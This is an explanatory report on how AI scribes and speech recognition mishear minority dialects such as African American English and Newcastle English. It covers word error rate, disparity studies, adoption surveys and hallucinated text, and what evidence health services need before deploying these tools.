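# Testing speech recognition on minority dialects before it is used in health care

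## How does a patient's speech become a medical record?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that converts recorded speech into written words. Doctors have dictated notes into it for decades. A newer product, the AI scribe, records the whole consultation, both patient and doctor. It transcribes the recording with ASR, then uses a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, to draft the clinical note. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it. Researchers also call these products ambient scribes, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England calls them ambient voice technology.

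ASR makes more mistakes with many speakers of African American English, Aboriginal English and other varieties far from the English of newsreaders. A health service that wants a scribe therefore has to find out how well it works for the people it will record, preferably before any of its drafts enter a real patient's record. Testing the transcript alone is not enough, because some transcription errors may never reach the record and wrong facts can enter it even when the transcript is perfect.

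### One sentence, from the microphone to the record

Take a man with stomach pain who tells his GP on a Friday morning, "The pain started on Tuesday night."

The microphone in the doctor's phone or laptop turns the patient's voice into an electrical signal, which the device measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that each later stage works on the output of the stage before it, never on the consultation itself, so anything the microphone misses is lost. Background noise or two people talking at once can blur the words. The microphone also can't pick up gestures. If the patient points to the lower right of his belly and says "here", the recording holds only "here". The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* describes a review of 27 articles in which researchers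 found that scribes sometimes miss gestures, facial expressions and emotional state.

The next step is automatic speech recognition (ASR). The software compares patterns in the signal with patterns from its training data, the recordings and text developers used to build it, and computes a probable sequence of words. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* (Alabbad and Alhoshan, 2026) reviewed 19 health studies that combined ASR with a language model. More than half used Whisper, an OpenAI model trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Even with that much training, several word sequences can fit the same stretch of sound, particularly when the speech is fast or the accent is rare in the training data. For example, "Tuesday" and "Thursday" sound similar. Suppose the software returns "pain started Thursday night".

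In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists who used an AI scribe in Dutch report that it turned pantoprazole, a stomach-acid drug, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and nebivolol, a drug for high blood pressure, into a statement that the patient reports no fun. Those errors are easy to spot. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) mentions that clinicians have also reported a less obvious error, "did" in place of "did not".

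The scribe also has to label who spoke. Its software groups the stretches of sound that seem to come from one voice, which engineers call diarization, and gives each voice a role such as doctor or patient. When this fails, the record can be wrong even if every word is correct. For example, the doctor's question "Any blood?" can be recorded as the patient reporting blood. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. Another draft included a conversation about someone else's chemotherapy orders, which a nurse had started in the same room.

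Correct speaker labels do not solve this entirely, since people talk about one another. A doctor in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* recalled a man who mentioned that his wife's leg hurt too. The remark may well have been correctly labeled as his, but his wife's leg pain still went into the note.

The language model now has a transcript and instructions about the format of the note. It builds the text piece by piece, each time adding a probable continuation of what is already there. For the man with stomach pain it might produce "Abdominal pain, onset Thursday night." This tidy clinical phrase no longer shows the transcript's clipped grammar, which might have made a reader suspicious. Kuhn warns that such notes read smoothly even when their content needs correcting, and Alabbad and Alhoshan describe cascading errors, in which the language model amplifies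 a mistake that ASR made.

The model can introduce errors even when the transcript is flawless. The most common error seems to be leaving out something clinically relevant that the person said. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribes in which omissions made up roughly three-quarters of all errors. The model can also give a detail too much weight. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, one doctor's patient mentioned heartburn in passing, and the draft listed it first, as the primary diagnosis. Some content has no basis in the consultation. Participants in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* reported a draft that described a patient's mood as euphoric when it was not. But the same scribe also turned an everyday exchange about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations" without losing the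 meaning.

Last, the doctor reads the draft. The law and the profession rely heavily on this step. Milbank Memorial Fund's *Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Primary Care* (2025) reports that the British Medical Association holds family doctors in the UK responsible for the notes they sign. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in ASR-generated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review took a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft in one simulation.

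But to see that "Thursday" is wrong, the GP has to remember "Tuesday". If she does not, the record will show a pain that began overnight instead of two and a half days earlier. If the draft leaves out the onset, she has to notice that it is missing, which is harder. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of scribes in service have measured time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors, so it is not known how often doctors do so in everyday use. A doctor who did not quite follow the patient's dialect has little to check the draft against, and this may happen most often with the patients whom ASR serves worst.

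### Accent, dialect and the mainstream variety

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, including the pronunciation of people who learned it as a second language. A dialect is a variety of a language with its own pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. A Polish nurse may speak textbook English with a Polish accent, while a patient from Glasgow may use words and verb forms that aren't in the textbook. If volunteers in a test read out sentences in the mainstream dialect, using their own accents, the test covers their pronunciation but not their grammar or vocabulary.

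The mainstream variety of a language is the one that courts, schools and other powerful institutions use, and the one that training data represents best. Linguistically, it is a dialect like any other, and its standing comes from the social position of the people who speak it.

A dialect has rules, which children learn at home without lessons, and a sentence that breaks those rules sounds wrong to other speakers. So when speech recognition software garbles a well-formed sentence of a dialect, the error is in the software, not in the patient's speech.

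African American English is a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Its grammar can mark distinctions that mainstream English leaves to context. For example, "he be coughing" means that he coughs regularly, whether or not he is coughing now.

Aboriginal English is the collective name for the varieties of English that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people speak in Australia. Some are close to mainstream Australian English, and others are closer to Kriol, a creole language of northern Australia. Many families speak one of these varieties as their home language.

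Doctors have noticed trouble in this area, though they tend to describe it as a problem with accents. Several of the clinicians in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* blamed transcription mistakes on accent or unclear audio. Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026) lists accents, and patients who speak English as a foreign language, among British GPs' worries. The list does not include dialect, but GPs may well use "accent" to cover both.

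### Word error rate

To score ASR, developers compare its output with a reference transcript, a human transcript that they treat as correct. The usual score is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), D is the number of deletions (words missing from the output), and I is the number of insertions (words in the output that nobody said). N is the number of words in the reference transcript. Before counting, a program lines up the output with the reference transcript in the way that gives the fewest errors.

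The man's sentence, "the pain started on Tuesday night", has six words, so N is 6. The software returned "pain started Thursday night". It deleted two words, "the" and "on", and substituted one, "Thursday" for "Tuesday". It inserted nothing, so WER is (1 + 2 + 0) / 6, or 50%. Only the wrong day could affect anybody's care, but the formula gives all three errors the same weight.

An error rate of 50% is very bad by laboratory standards. Conformer, a system that Google presented in 2020, had error rates of 2.1% and 4.3% on the easier and harder parts of LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, according to Alabbad and Alhoshan. But volunteers reading books aloud produce some of the easiest speech to transcribe, far easier than the speech in a consultation.

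WER can exceed 100%, because insertions add to the top of the fraction but not to the bottom. If a patient says "no pain" and the software returns "I know the pain", it has replaced "no" with "know" and inserted "I" and "the". Three errors against a reference of two words give a WER of 150%. Very short answers are prone to this, as are noisy stretches in which the software produces words that nobody spoke. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* separately counts "target word errors", which include only substitutions and deletions. That count cannot exceed the number of words spoken, but it leaves out invented words, which can be as harmful in a medical record as lost ones.

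### How many doctors use scribes, and what "before deployment" means

Estimates of how many doctors use a scribe depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 UK GPs and found that 40% currently used one, on average in 60% of their consultations, and that another 23% had used one and stopped. Weighting the answers raised the share of current users to 43%. Yet *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that only 14% of 1,003 UK GPs surveyed in August 2025 were users. Growth in use and differences in how each team found its GPs could each account for part of the gap.

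Australian surveys also give different figures, but the reason is clearer. *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year* (Wisbey, 2025) reports that use rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025 in a poll by newsGP, the news site of the Australian college of GPs. The question was about scribes "in your general practice", so a GP could say yes because a colleague used one. *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (The Medical Republic, 2026) reports the answers to a narrower question, whether the GP personally uses a scribe for consulting. Of 1,535 GPs, 18.7% said yes. One in five is probably the better estimate of routine personal use among Australian GPs.

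In the United States, a January 2026 survey by Doximity, a networking company for physicians, found that 29% of respondents used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes, up from 20% in April 2025. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar figure, 28%, for the broader category of AI that documents billing codes, charts or visit notes. Hospitals are further along. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) finds that, of the 2,784 American hospitals that keep their records on software from Epic, the country's largest supplier, 62.6% belonged to a health system that had adopted a scribe or was installing one by June 2025. Physicians can take up the tools quickly once a system adopts them. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) studied a staggered rollout in one large academic network and found that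 use became nearly universal among eligible physicians.

An AI scribe normally goes through vendor testing, purchase and a local pilot before rollout, and "before deployment" can refer to any point in that process. The vendor chooses the recordings it tests on. At purchase, the buyer checks the paperwork. UK professional bodies advise doctors to use only scribes that are registered as medical devices and have been through clinical safety and data protection assessments, and in June 2025 NHS England wrote to GPs asking them to stop using products that did not meet its standards. That paperwork doesn't have to include results for any particular dialect. Even so, the Milbank Memorial Fund describes the requirements as a barrier for small GP practices, which deliver most British primary care.

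In a pilot, a few clinicians try the tool, often with real patients. If the tool's drafts go into those patients' notes, the service has already deployed it for them. The service completes a strictly pre-deployment test before any output enters a real record. The test might use volunteers' recordings, or consultations whose drafts the service throws away.

Evaluation often starts after a scribe is already in use. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* (Morris, Shand and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent study of four NHS trusts, with results due in February 2027. Only trusts that already use a scribe are eligible. The study will measure time, cost and staff experience, but not the clinical accuracy of the notes.

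Many GPs, meanwhile, skip the purchase and pilot stages. The users whom Derksen and colleagues surveyed named 34 different scribes. When asked why they had picked theirs, 63% cited a colleague's recommendation, 26% said their practice had commissioned it, and 13% said their regional health body had. Users could give more than one reason. A GP who signs up on a colleague's advice may start using a scribe with patients after only the vendor's own testing, with no purchase or pilot at which anyone would ask about dialect.

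## How much worse is recognition for minority dialects, and is the gap closing?

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested five commercial systems, made by Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. Those systems are long out of date, but researchers still compare new results with these figures.

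### The 2020 comparison

The speech came from two archives of interviews that linguists had collected to study how Americans talk. The Black speakers lived in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a rural and almost entirely African American community in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and in Humboldt County, a rural part of northern California. The team extracted clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee was talking, then matched the two sets by speaker age, speaker gender and clip length. That left 2,141 clips from each group, 19.8 hours in all. The interviewees talked freely, so their speech is closer to what is heard in a consultation than audiobook recordings are, though none of it is clinical.

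Every system did worse with the Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate overall, had a WER of 27% for them and 15% for the white speakers. Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. So a Black speaker using the best system could expect more errors than a white speaker using the worst one. Koenecke and colleagues suggest treating a transcript with a WER above 50% as unusable. Averaged across the five systems, 23% of the Black speakers' clips exceeded that threshold, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

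The study grouped people by race, but the results suggest that the gap is due to dialect. A linguist counted the features of African American English in 150 of the Black speakers' clips and divided each count by the number of words in the clip to get its dialect density. One 13-word clip from Princeville, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name", had three such features of pronunciation and two of grammar, for a density of 0.38. Average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester. Median WER followed the same order, at 38%, 31% and 20%. Rochester's 20% is close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

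To test whether word choice caused the gap, the team searched the interviews for identical short phrases said by a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age. They found 206 pairs of phrases, each five to eight words long, such as "and then a lot of the". The systems still made about twice as many errors when the speaker was Black. Microsoft's WER, for example, was 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. Since the words were identical, the difference must come from how the recordings sound, whether because of pronunciation, rhythm or something about the recording itself.

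This test included a phrase only if a white Californian had said exactly the same words, which excludes most sentences with the grammar of African American English. For example, one speaker in the archive said "He a pastor", which would be unlikely to have a match. The test therefore shows that differences in sound alone are enough to produce a gap, but it doesn't rule out that grammar adds to it.

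The study's design also could not fully separate dialect from place and equipment. All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California. Princeville, which had the highest error rate, was the only site where interviewers used cassette tape. Koenecke and colleagues thought the tape was unlikely to affect their main results. The comparison between Washington and Rochester supports their view, because interviewers used digital recorders in both cities and the one whose speakers used more dialect features still had more errors.

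On the identical phrases, WER averaged over the five systems was about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The gap is 9 or 10 percentage points, compared with 16 on the full clips, but the ratio is still roughly two to one. A system that halved everyone's errors would also halve the gap in points and leave the ratio unchanged. For a patient whose words end up in a medical record, the number of extra errors probably matters more than the ratio, so the gaps below are in points.

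### Sixteen systems, 2021 to 2025

Speech recognition has improved greatly on the usual tests. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) puts the word error rate (WER) of the best systems in 2005 at around 20–30%. The leaders on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, now average about 4.4%, with around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. These averages don't show whether recognition of minority dialects has improved as much.

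In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested whether the gap is closing. They ran 16 systems on eight datasets that none of the systems' developers had used for testing. The systems were released between October 2021 and November 2025 by developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Each dataset contains a mainstream accent, either Mainstream US English or Standard Southern British English, and several other accents. Seven of the eight contain only read-aloud speech.

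For each dataset, the team calculated the gap between the mainstream accent and the accent with the highest average WER. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English compared with Mainstream US English in passages from *The Little Prince*. A typical accent in the same dataset would show a smaller gap, but a health service has reason to care about the worst case, since some of its patients may have that accent.

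Only two of the eight datasets showed a statistically significant narrowing of the gap over time, measured by the rank correlation between a system's release date and the size of its gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every newer system had a smaller gap than all the older ones, and 0 would mean no consistent direction. One of the two was L2-Arctic, sentences read by people whose first languages include Vietnamese, Korean and Arabic, with a correlation of −0.60. The system that did best on its Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. The other, a collection of regional accents from Britain and Ireland, had a correlation of −0.75, but the gap there grew again with each of the last few releases. The newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, had a gap of 9.2 points, no better than the average for the whole period.

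The other six datasets show no significant trend, but the test could easily miss a slow improvement. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in size to count as significant. The results do rule out the idea that each new generation of systems reliably narrows the gap between dialects.

The study's most striking result comes from very short sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. On these, Meta's MMS did 65 points worse than OpenAI's Whisper large-v2, which was released in December 2022, five months before MMS. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, not to beat Whisper at English, and acknowledged in its own report that Whisper did better on some standard tests. A clinic would have had little reason to replace Whisper with MMS. The sample is also small, since the collection has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or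 about five for each.

The pattern extends beyond that one case. Metzger and colleagues took every pair of systems in which the later one did worse than the earlier one, and averaged the drop. In all eight datasets the average drop was bigger for the minority accent than for the mainstream one, and in six the difference was statistically significant. On the sentences with the 65-point fall, the average drop was 14.4 points for Nkore speakers and 2.6 for speakers of Mainstream US English. Even NVIDIA's Canary, released in 2025 and a leader on the standard ranking, turned a Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" into "turn me a say". Whisper large-v2 had transcribed it correctly two and a half years earlier.

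Metzger and colleagues think new systems slip more on some accents than others because developers do too little testing on varied accents. Ten technical reports cover the 16 systems and list 61 evaluations, of which 12 used a dataset built with several accents in mind. Four of the reports listed no such dataset. Mainstream US English was always tested, so a developer would notice if a new model handled it badly. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly. That would require comparing developers who check accents with developers who don't, while holding other differences between their systems constant.

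These results apply only partly to people who grew up speaking a minority dialect. Most of the speakers learned English as a second language, and none of the datasets was collected to represent African American or Aboriginal English. The only set of native regional accents covers Britain and Ireland, and its Irish sample is 50 clips, all of men. Reading from a script also removes dialect grammar and vocabulary. The gaps may therefore be a different size for native dialects. The point about unchecked regressions is more applicable, because developers rarely test on those dialects either. Of the ten reports, only Whisper's lists the Corpus of Regional African American Language, the archive from which Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings of Black speakers. The count of 12 appears to leave it out.

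### African American English on newer systems

The direct evidence for African American English is less complete. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, describes higher error rates for speakers of the dialect as a consistent finding. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports an average WER of 20% for African American speakers in the Pacific Northwest and 15% for white speakers. This gap is smaller than the one reported in 2020, but the people and recordings were different, so the two results don't establish a trend.

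The newest study, Mojarad and Tang's *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (November 2026), measured how much two common features of the dialect each raised the error rate. One is shortening the consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes". The other is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Mojarad and Tang ran five models on 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from an enlarged version of the same archive.

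Leaving out the verb raised the WER of the whole utterance, while shortened consonants mostly affected only the word they occurred in. Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the extra errors that came with either feature. A speaker of African American English would therefore get a better transcript from the larger model but could still face about as many extra errors because of the dialect.

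Mojarad and Tang used an archive that contains only African American speakers, so without a white comparison group their study can't update the 2020 error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Their recordings also span half a century. Of the 223 speakers, 108 gave their interviews in Detroit or Washington between 1966 and 1969, and both the dialect and the microphones have changed since.

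My best reading of all this would be easier to defend if someone had rerun the 2020 test.

Koenecke and colleagues put their data and code online, so running the same clips through a 2026 system would take little work, but none of these studies does so. The gap in percentage points has probably shrunk since 2020 because good systems now make fewer errors with everyone. It is much less clear whether the ratio between the groups' error rates has also shrunk.

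### Software against human listeners

These studies all compare how well software does with different speakers. Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology compared software with people instead, and the result looks far more encouraging. In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, they gave native Dutch listeners and several ASR systems the same recordings of children, older adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. The software did about as well as the listeners, and in some cases better.

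For *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, one of two student projects behind the benchmark, Huisman (2026) asked 20 adults to type out 40 sentences spoken by children aged 7 to 11. The adults' word error rate (WER) was 17.6%. Google Telephony, a commercial system tuned for phone calls, scored 12.8%, and a model trained at Delft scored 18.5%. Neither system's score was statistically significantly different from the adults'. The ten adults who were parents or carers of a Dutch-speaking child did no better than the other ten.

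Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech compared to AI-based ASR systems* compared Dutch listeners with speech recognition software on ten Flemish sentences from each of four regions. The software made fewer errors. When they made mistakes, listeners more often guessed something that fitted the context, while the software more often produced an unrelated word.

This is consistent with the American findings, because software can match the average listener and still do much worse with one group than another. Flemish is also a poor example of a neglected dialect. The Delft model was trained on about 690 hours of speech, more than a third of it Flemish, according to Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*.

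A human baseline helps distinguish a hard recording from a bad system. Suppose the software has a WER of 8% with mainstream speakers and 24% with speakers of a dialect. If listeners who know the dialect score 6% and 7% on the same recordings, the software is missing words that people can hear. If those listeners score 6% and 22%, the dialect recordings may be noisy or the microphone badly placed, and a different ASR system might not help much. The 2020 study had no such baseline, but its human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' clips and 11% of the white speakers' clips. Removing those clips left the results nearly identical, so poor audio can't account for much of the gap in WER between the two groups.

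Software can seem as accurate as people, though, if the listeners don't know the dialect and mishear it too. *Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* compared Whisper with 75 people transcribing English sentences, half of them spoken with a Spanish accent, and found that the accent affected both similarly. When accuracy drops by a similar amount for people and software, that is a reason to ask who the listeners were before excusing the software.

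The rules of the listening test also matter. Huisman let people hear each clip only once, because listeners can't replay speech in conversation. In a small trial beforehand, one participant had an error rate of 20.4% after a single hearing and 13.7% when allowed up to three. Practice helped, since the second attempt came straight after the first, but the improvement is about as large as the gap between the listeners and Google's system. A doctor who isn't sure whether a patient said Tuesday or Thursday can also ask, which neither the volunteers nor the software could do.

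### Equal averages, unequal groups

Suppose a test like the Flemish one uses ten sentences of similar length from each of four regions. The listeners have a WER of 15% in every region, while the software has 8% in three regions and 36% in the fourth. Both average 15%, so a report that gave only the averages would make them look equally accurate, even though the software would get more than a third of the words wrong for a patient from the fourth region.

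A hospital that chooses the system with the lowest average WER may choose the worst one for a particular patient. Zhang and colleagues tested nine company systems and three of their own on Dutch and Flemish. Google's Chirp 2 had the lowest average WER of the twelve on every set of recordings from people without a speech impairment. It came last on recordings of a man with severe dysarthria, a condition that makes it hard to control the muscles used in speaking, partly because it inserted words he had not said.

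An average can also hide which speakers account for it. Every system in that study seemed to do better on Flemish than on Dutch, but much of the difference came from the non-native speakers. Their error rates were roughly 6 to 15 points lower in Flemish, possibly because of what they happened to say or how long their sentences were.

In the same study, being a non-native speaker or having severe dysarthria mattered more for most of the twelve systems than where in the Netherlands or Flanders a native speaker came from. Zhang and colleagues infer that ordinary training data already covers this regional variation well, so a gap for regional speech is not inevitable. They also found, as Metzger and colleagues did for English, that a company's update did not always improve results for every group or narrow the gaps between them.

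Results for a whole dialect group can also hide differences between speakers. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) studied 13 men who spoke non-standard varieties of British English. Accuracy varied from one man to the next, partly with how often they hesitated and how precisely they articulated. In the Dutch children's test, the two sentences that listeners found hardest came from the same nine-year-old, with error rates of 81% and 56%. Only eight sentences in the test came from nine-year-olds, so that one child made the whole age group look difficult.

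## Why do systems mishear some dialects?

ASR software chooses a transcript by weighing how well a sequence of words fits the sound and how likely that sequence is. Older systems used an acoustic model for the sounds and a separate language model for the word sequences, while Whisper and many newer systems use one network for both. Both kinds of system learn these patterns from training data, and a dialect can differ from them in its sounds, words or grammar.

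### Unfamiliar sounds

The most detailed catalogue of such errors comes from Newcastle, in north-east England. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) ran recordings of 83 local people talking freely through Rev AI, a commercial system. They chose Rev AI because it did best of four systems on speech from the same archive, but its average word error rate was still about 32%. Two phoneticians then compared the transcripts with the audio and traced errors to features of the dialect, leaving out errors caused by noise or overlapping speech and any they could not confidently link to a feature.

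Of the remaining 3,005 errors, 61% came from pronunciation, 20% from local vocabulary and 8% from grammar. In another 10%, the software had replaced a dialect form with its mainstream equivalent. The rest were American spellings and missing plural endings.

Vowels caused the most trouble. Many Newcastle speakers pronounce "like" with a vowel close to the one a southerner uses in "lake", and Rev AI wrote "lake". Similarly, it transcribed "mind" as "mean". Speakers there also often make a "t" partly in the throat, which leaves little of the consonant for the software to detect. This caused 254 errors, including "bottom" transcribed as "bump" and "Saturday" as "Sunday".

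Serditova and Tang measured the vowels of "face" and "goat" in 12 of the speakers to check that the errors followed the pronunciation. In mainstream southern English the tongue moves during these vowels, while in the Newcastle versions it moves less or moves towards the centre of the mouth. The speaker with only one error of this kind had clearly mainstream vowels, while a man with 15 and a woman with 12 had strongly local ones. But those two shared a recording, so its quality may have contributed to their errors.

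### Unfamiliar words and grammar

The word "aye" (yes) accounted for 38% of the errors on Newcastle's local vocabulary. Missing it when a patient answers a question about chest pain could matter more than missing a whole sentence of small talk. Rev AI also misrecognized "nowt" (nothing), "bairn" (child) and the names of nearby places such as Sunderland and Gateshead. Men had more vocabulary errors than women, with model estimates of about nine per man and five per woman, probably because men used more local words.

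The grammatical errors were fewer, but some changed the meaning. "Divn't" means "don't", but Rev AI wrote "didn't". With that error, a patient's "I divn't take the tablets" would become a statement about the past instead of a continuing habit. A phrase can also combine several dialect features. "Wor lass gans" ("our lass goes"), which has a local pronoun, noun and verb, was transcribed as "we were asking".

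Mojarad and Tang describe a 2020 experiment in which systems from Google and Mozilla made more errors on the African American English "be" that marks a habit, as in "he be coughing", than on other uses of "be". The errors extended to the words around it. For instance, a system can transcribe "be comin'" as "became", which loses both the verb and the sense that something happens regularly.

### The pull towards likelier wording

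When a sound is unclear, software relies on what people usually say, which often helps. In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) transcribed interviews from Washington, DC, with and without a separate language model. Adding the model cut errors on the words they were studying from 12,734 to 8,283. The share of those errors in which the software picked a word one sound away from the correct one fell from 7.9% to 3.3%.

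But their language model was trained on transcripts of Washington interviews, including the ones in the test, so its training data matched the dialect and contained the correct answers. A commercial system's language model is trained mostly on mainstream text, and it can turn a correct dialect sentence into something the patient did not say.

When a system replaces a speaker's words with more standard ones, the result is often harmless. Rev AI changed "me life" to "my life" and "five year" to "five years" without altering the meaning. It also changed "tummy" to "stomach", which matters more in a medical record because many people use "tummy" for the whole belly. The same thing happens in other languages. *Dialect Matters* (2026) describes systems trained first on mainstream Indian languages and then on Garhwali, a language of the Indian Himalayas. The earlier training made them substantially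 worse at keeping Garhwali words that Hindi lacks.

The pull toward standard German varies in strength. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025) found that the best system they tried on dialects of south-east Germany sometimes changed the grammar to standard German but often stayed close to what the speaker had said.

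### Too little training speech

A shortage of examples underlies all of this. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections of training text. They also note that common quality filters remove it more often than mainstream English. Those collections contain writing rather than speech, but they influence which words a language model predicts. A small sign of the same imbalance is that Rev AI wrote "math" for "maths" even though the researchers had set it to UK English.

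More training data does not solve the problem if it comes from the same sources. Mojarad and Tang (2026) compared two versions of one system, trained on 250 and 2,500 hours from the same collection of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. The tenfold increase lowered the WER on African American English only from 56.4% to 55.3%. The smallest version of Whisper, which was trained on far more, and more varied, audio, had a WER of 28.5%. The systems also differ in design, so training data can't account for the whole difference, but variety probably helped.

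Even a small amount of training speech from the speakers a system mishears can help. *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of recordings of Australian, Indian and Chinese English speakers discussing research papers, includes an experiment in which a little extra training on the recordings improved Whisper considerably. Some of that gain may have come from learning the technical jargon rather than the accents. Balanced training data does not guarantee equal results either. Mojarad and Tang mention a study of Irish in which recognition still differed between dialects after researchers balanced the data across them.

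### Invented text during pauses

Sometimes the software writes words when nobody is speaking. In 2024 Koenecke and another group of colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper from AphasiaBank, an archive for the study of a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused for longer. Fortune (2024) reported that Whisper also invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Hospitals were already using such tools to transcribe appointments at the time.

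Zolkepli's explanation is that the part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model prompted by the audio. When the audio provides little information, the model still produces a likely sentence because it was trained to. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) suggests that larger speech models may be more prone to this because their learned bias toward likely wording is stronger.

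Those findings date from 2024, but the fault persists. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3, which is still very widely used, on 42 clips of an empty room, and it wrote words for 26 of them. Systems built on newer language models also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of recordings that contained only noise, and FunASR for 29.3%. In *HalluAudio* (2026), GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about rising tuition costs from a recording with no intelligible speech. *HALAS* (2026) tested seven modern systems on recordings of real speech, and all of them invented text. The recordings differ too much between these studies to show whether the problem is shrinking.

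Training a model not to write words during silence can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, which a Malaysian group had retrained partly on audio without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's empty-room clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of the short phrases in other clips, compared with 69.8% for the model it was based on. For a patient who answers in one word, missing speech could be the worse fault. Zolkepli then retrained Whisper on both silent clips and clips of the same phrases being spoken. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the empty-room clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases, though it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

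None of these experiments compared dialects, so any link to dialect is indirect. Longer silences give the software more chances to invent text, which may matter for speakers of Aboriginal English, because long silences can be quite ordinary in their conversations.

### Is sound the main cause?

In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang, Wassink and Levow conclude that differences in sound, rather than in vocabulary or grammar, are a primary source of the gap in accuracy between groups. In 2022 they tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on 16 people from Washington State. Four were African American, four white, four ChicanX (of Mexican heritage) and four Yakama (a Native American people). Average WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers. The gaps varied by system.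 IBM's WER was 21% for both white and African American speakers, while Google's was 16% for white speakers and 26% for African American speakers.

The team looked for eleven pronunciation features, such as whether "pin" and "pen" sound alike, whether "cot" and "caught" sound different, and whether "test" loses its last consonant. They also devised a phonetic error rate, which compares the sounds the person made, as linguists wrote them down, with the dictionary pronunciation of the words the software produced. If someone says "caught" and the software writes "cot", WER counts a full error, but only one of the word's three sounds differs, so its phonetic error rate is 33%.

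Phonetic error rates were 42% to 54% lower than WER, depending on the system. The team takes this as evidence that sound is to blame, but the evidence is weak because almost any wrong word shares some sounds with the right one, so the phonetic rate would be lower than WER whatever the cause. The measure can also count a correct transcription as an error. If a speaker drops the last "t" of "test" and the software writes "test", the dictionary pronunciation includes a sound that the speaker did not make.

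The evidence linking errors to particular features is also weak. The team reports error counts for three of the eleven features, and those three coincided with 13 of the 1,854 errors Apple's system made for African American speakers. When the team checked a sample of errors against the audio, about 85% of those it had attributed to pronunciation did show the expected feature.

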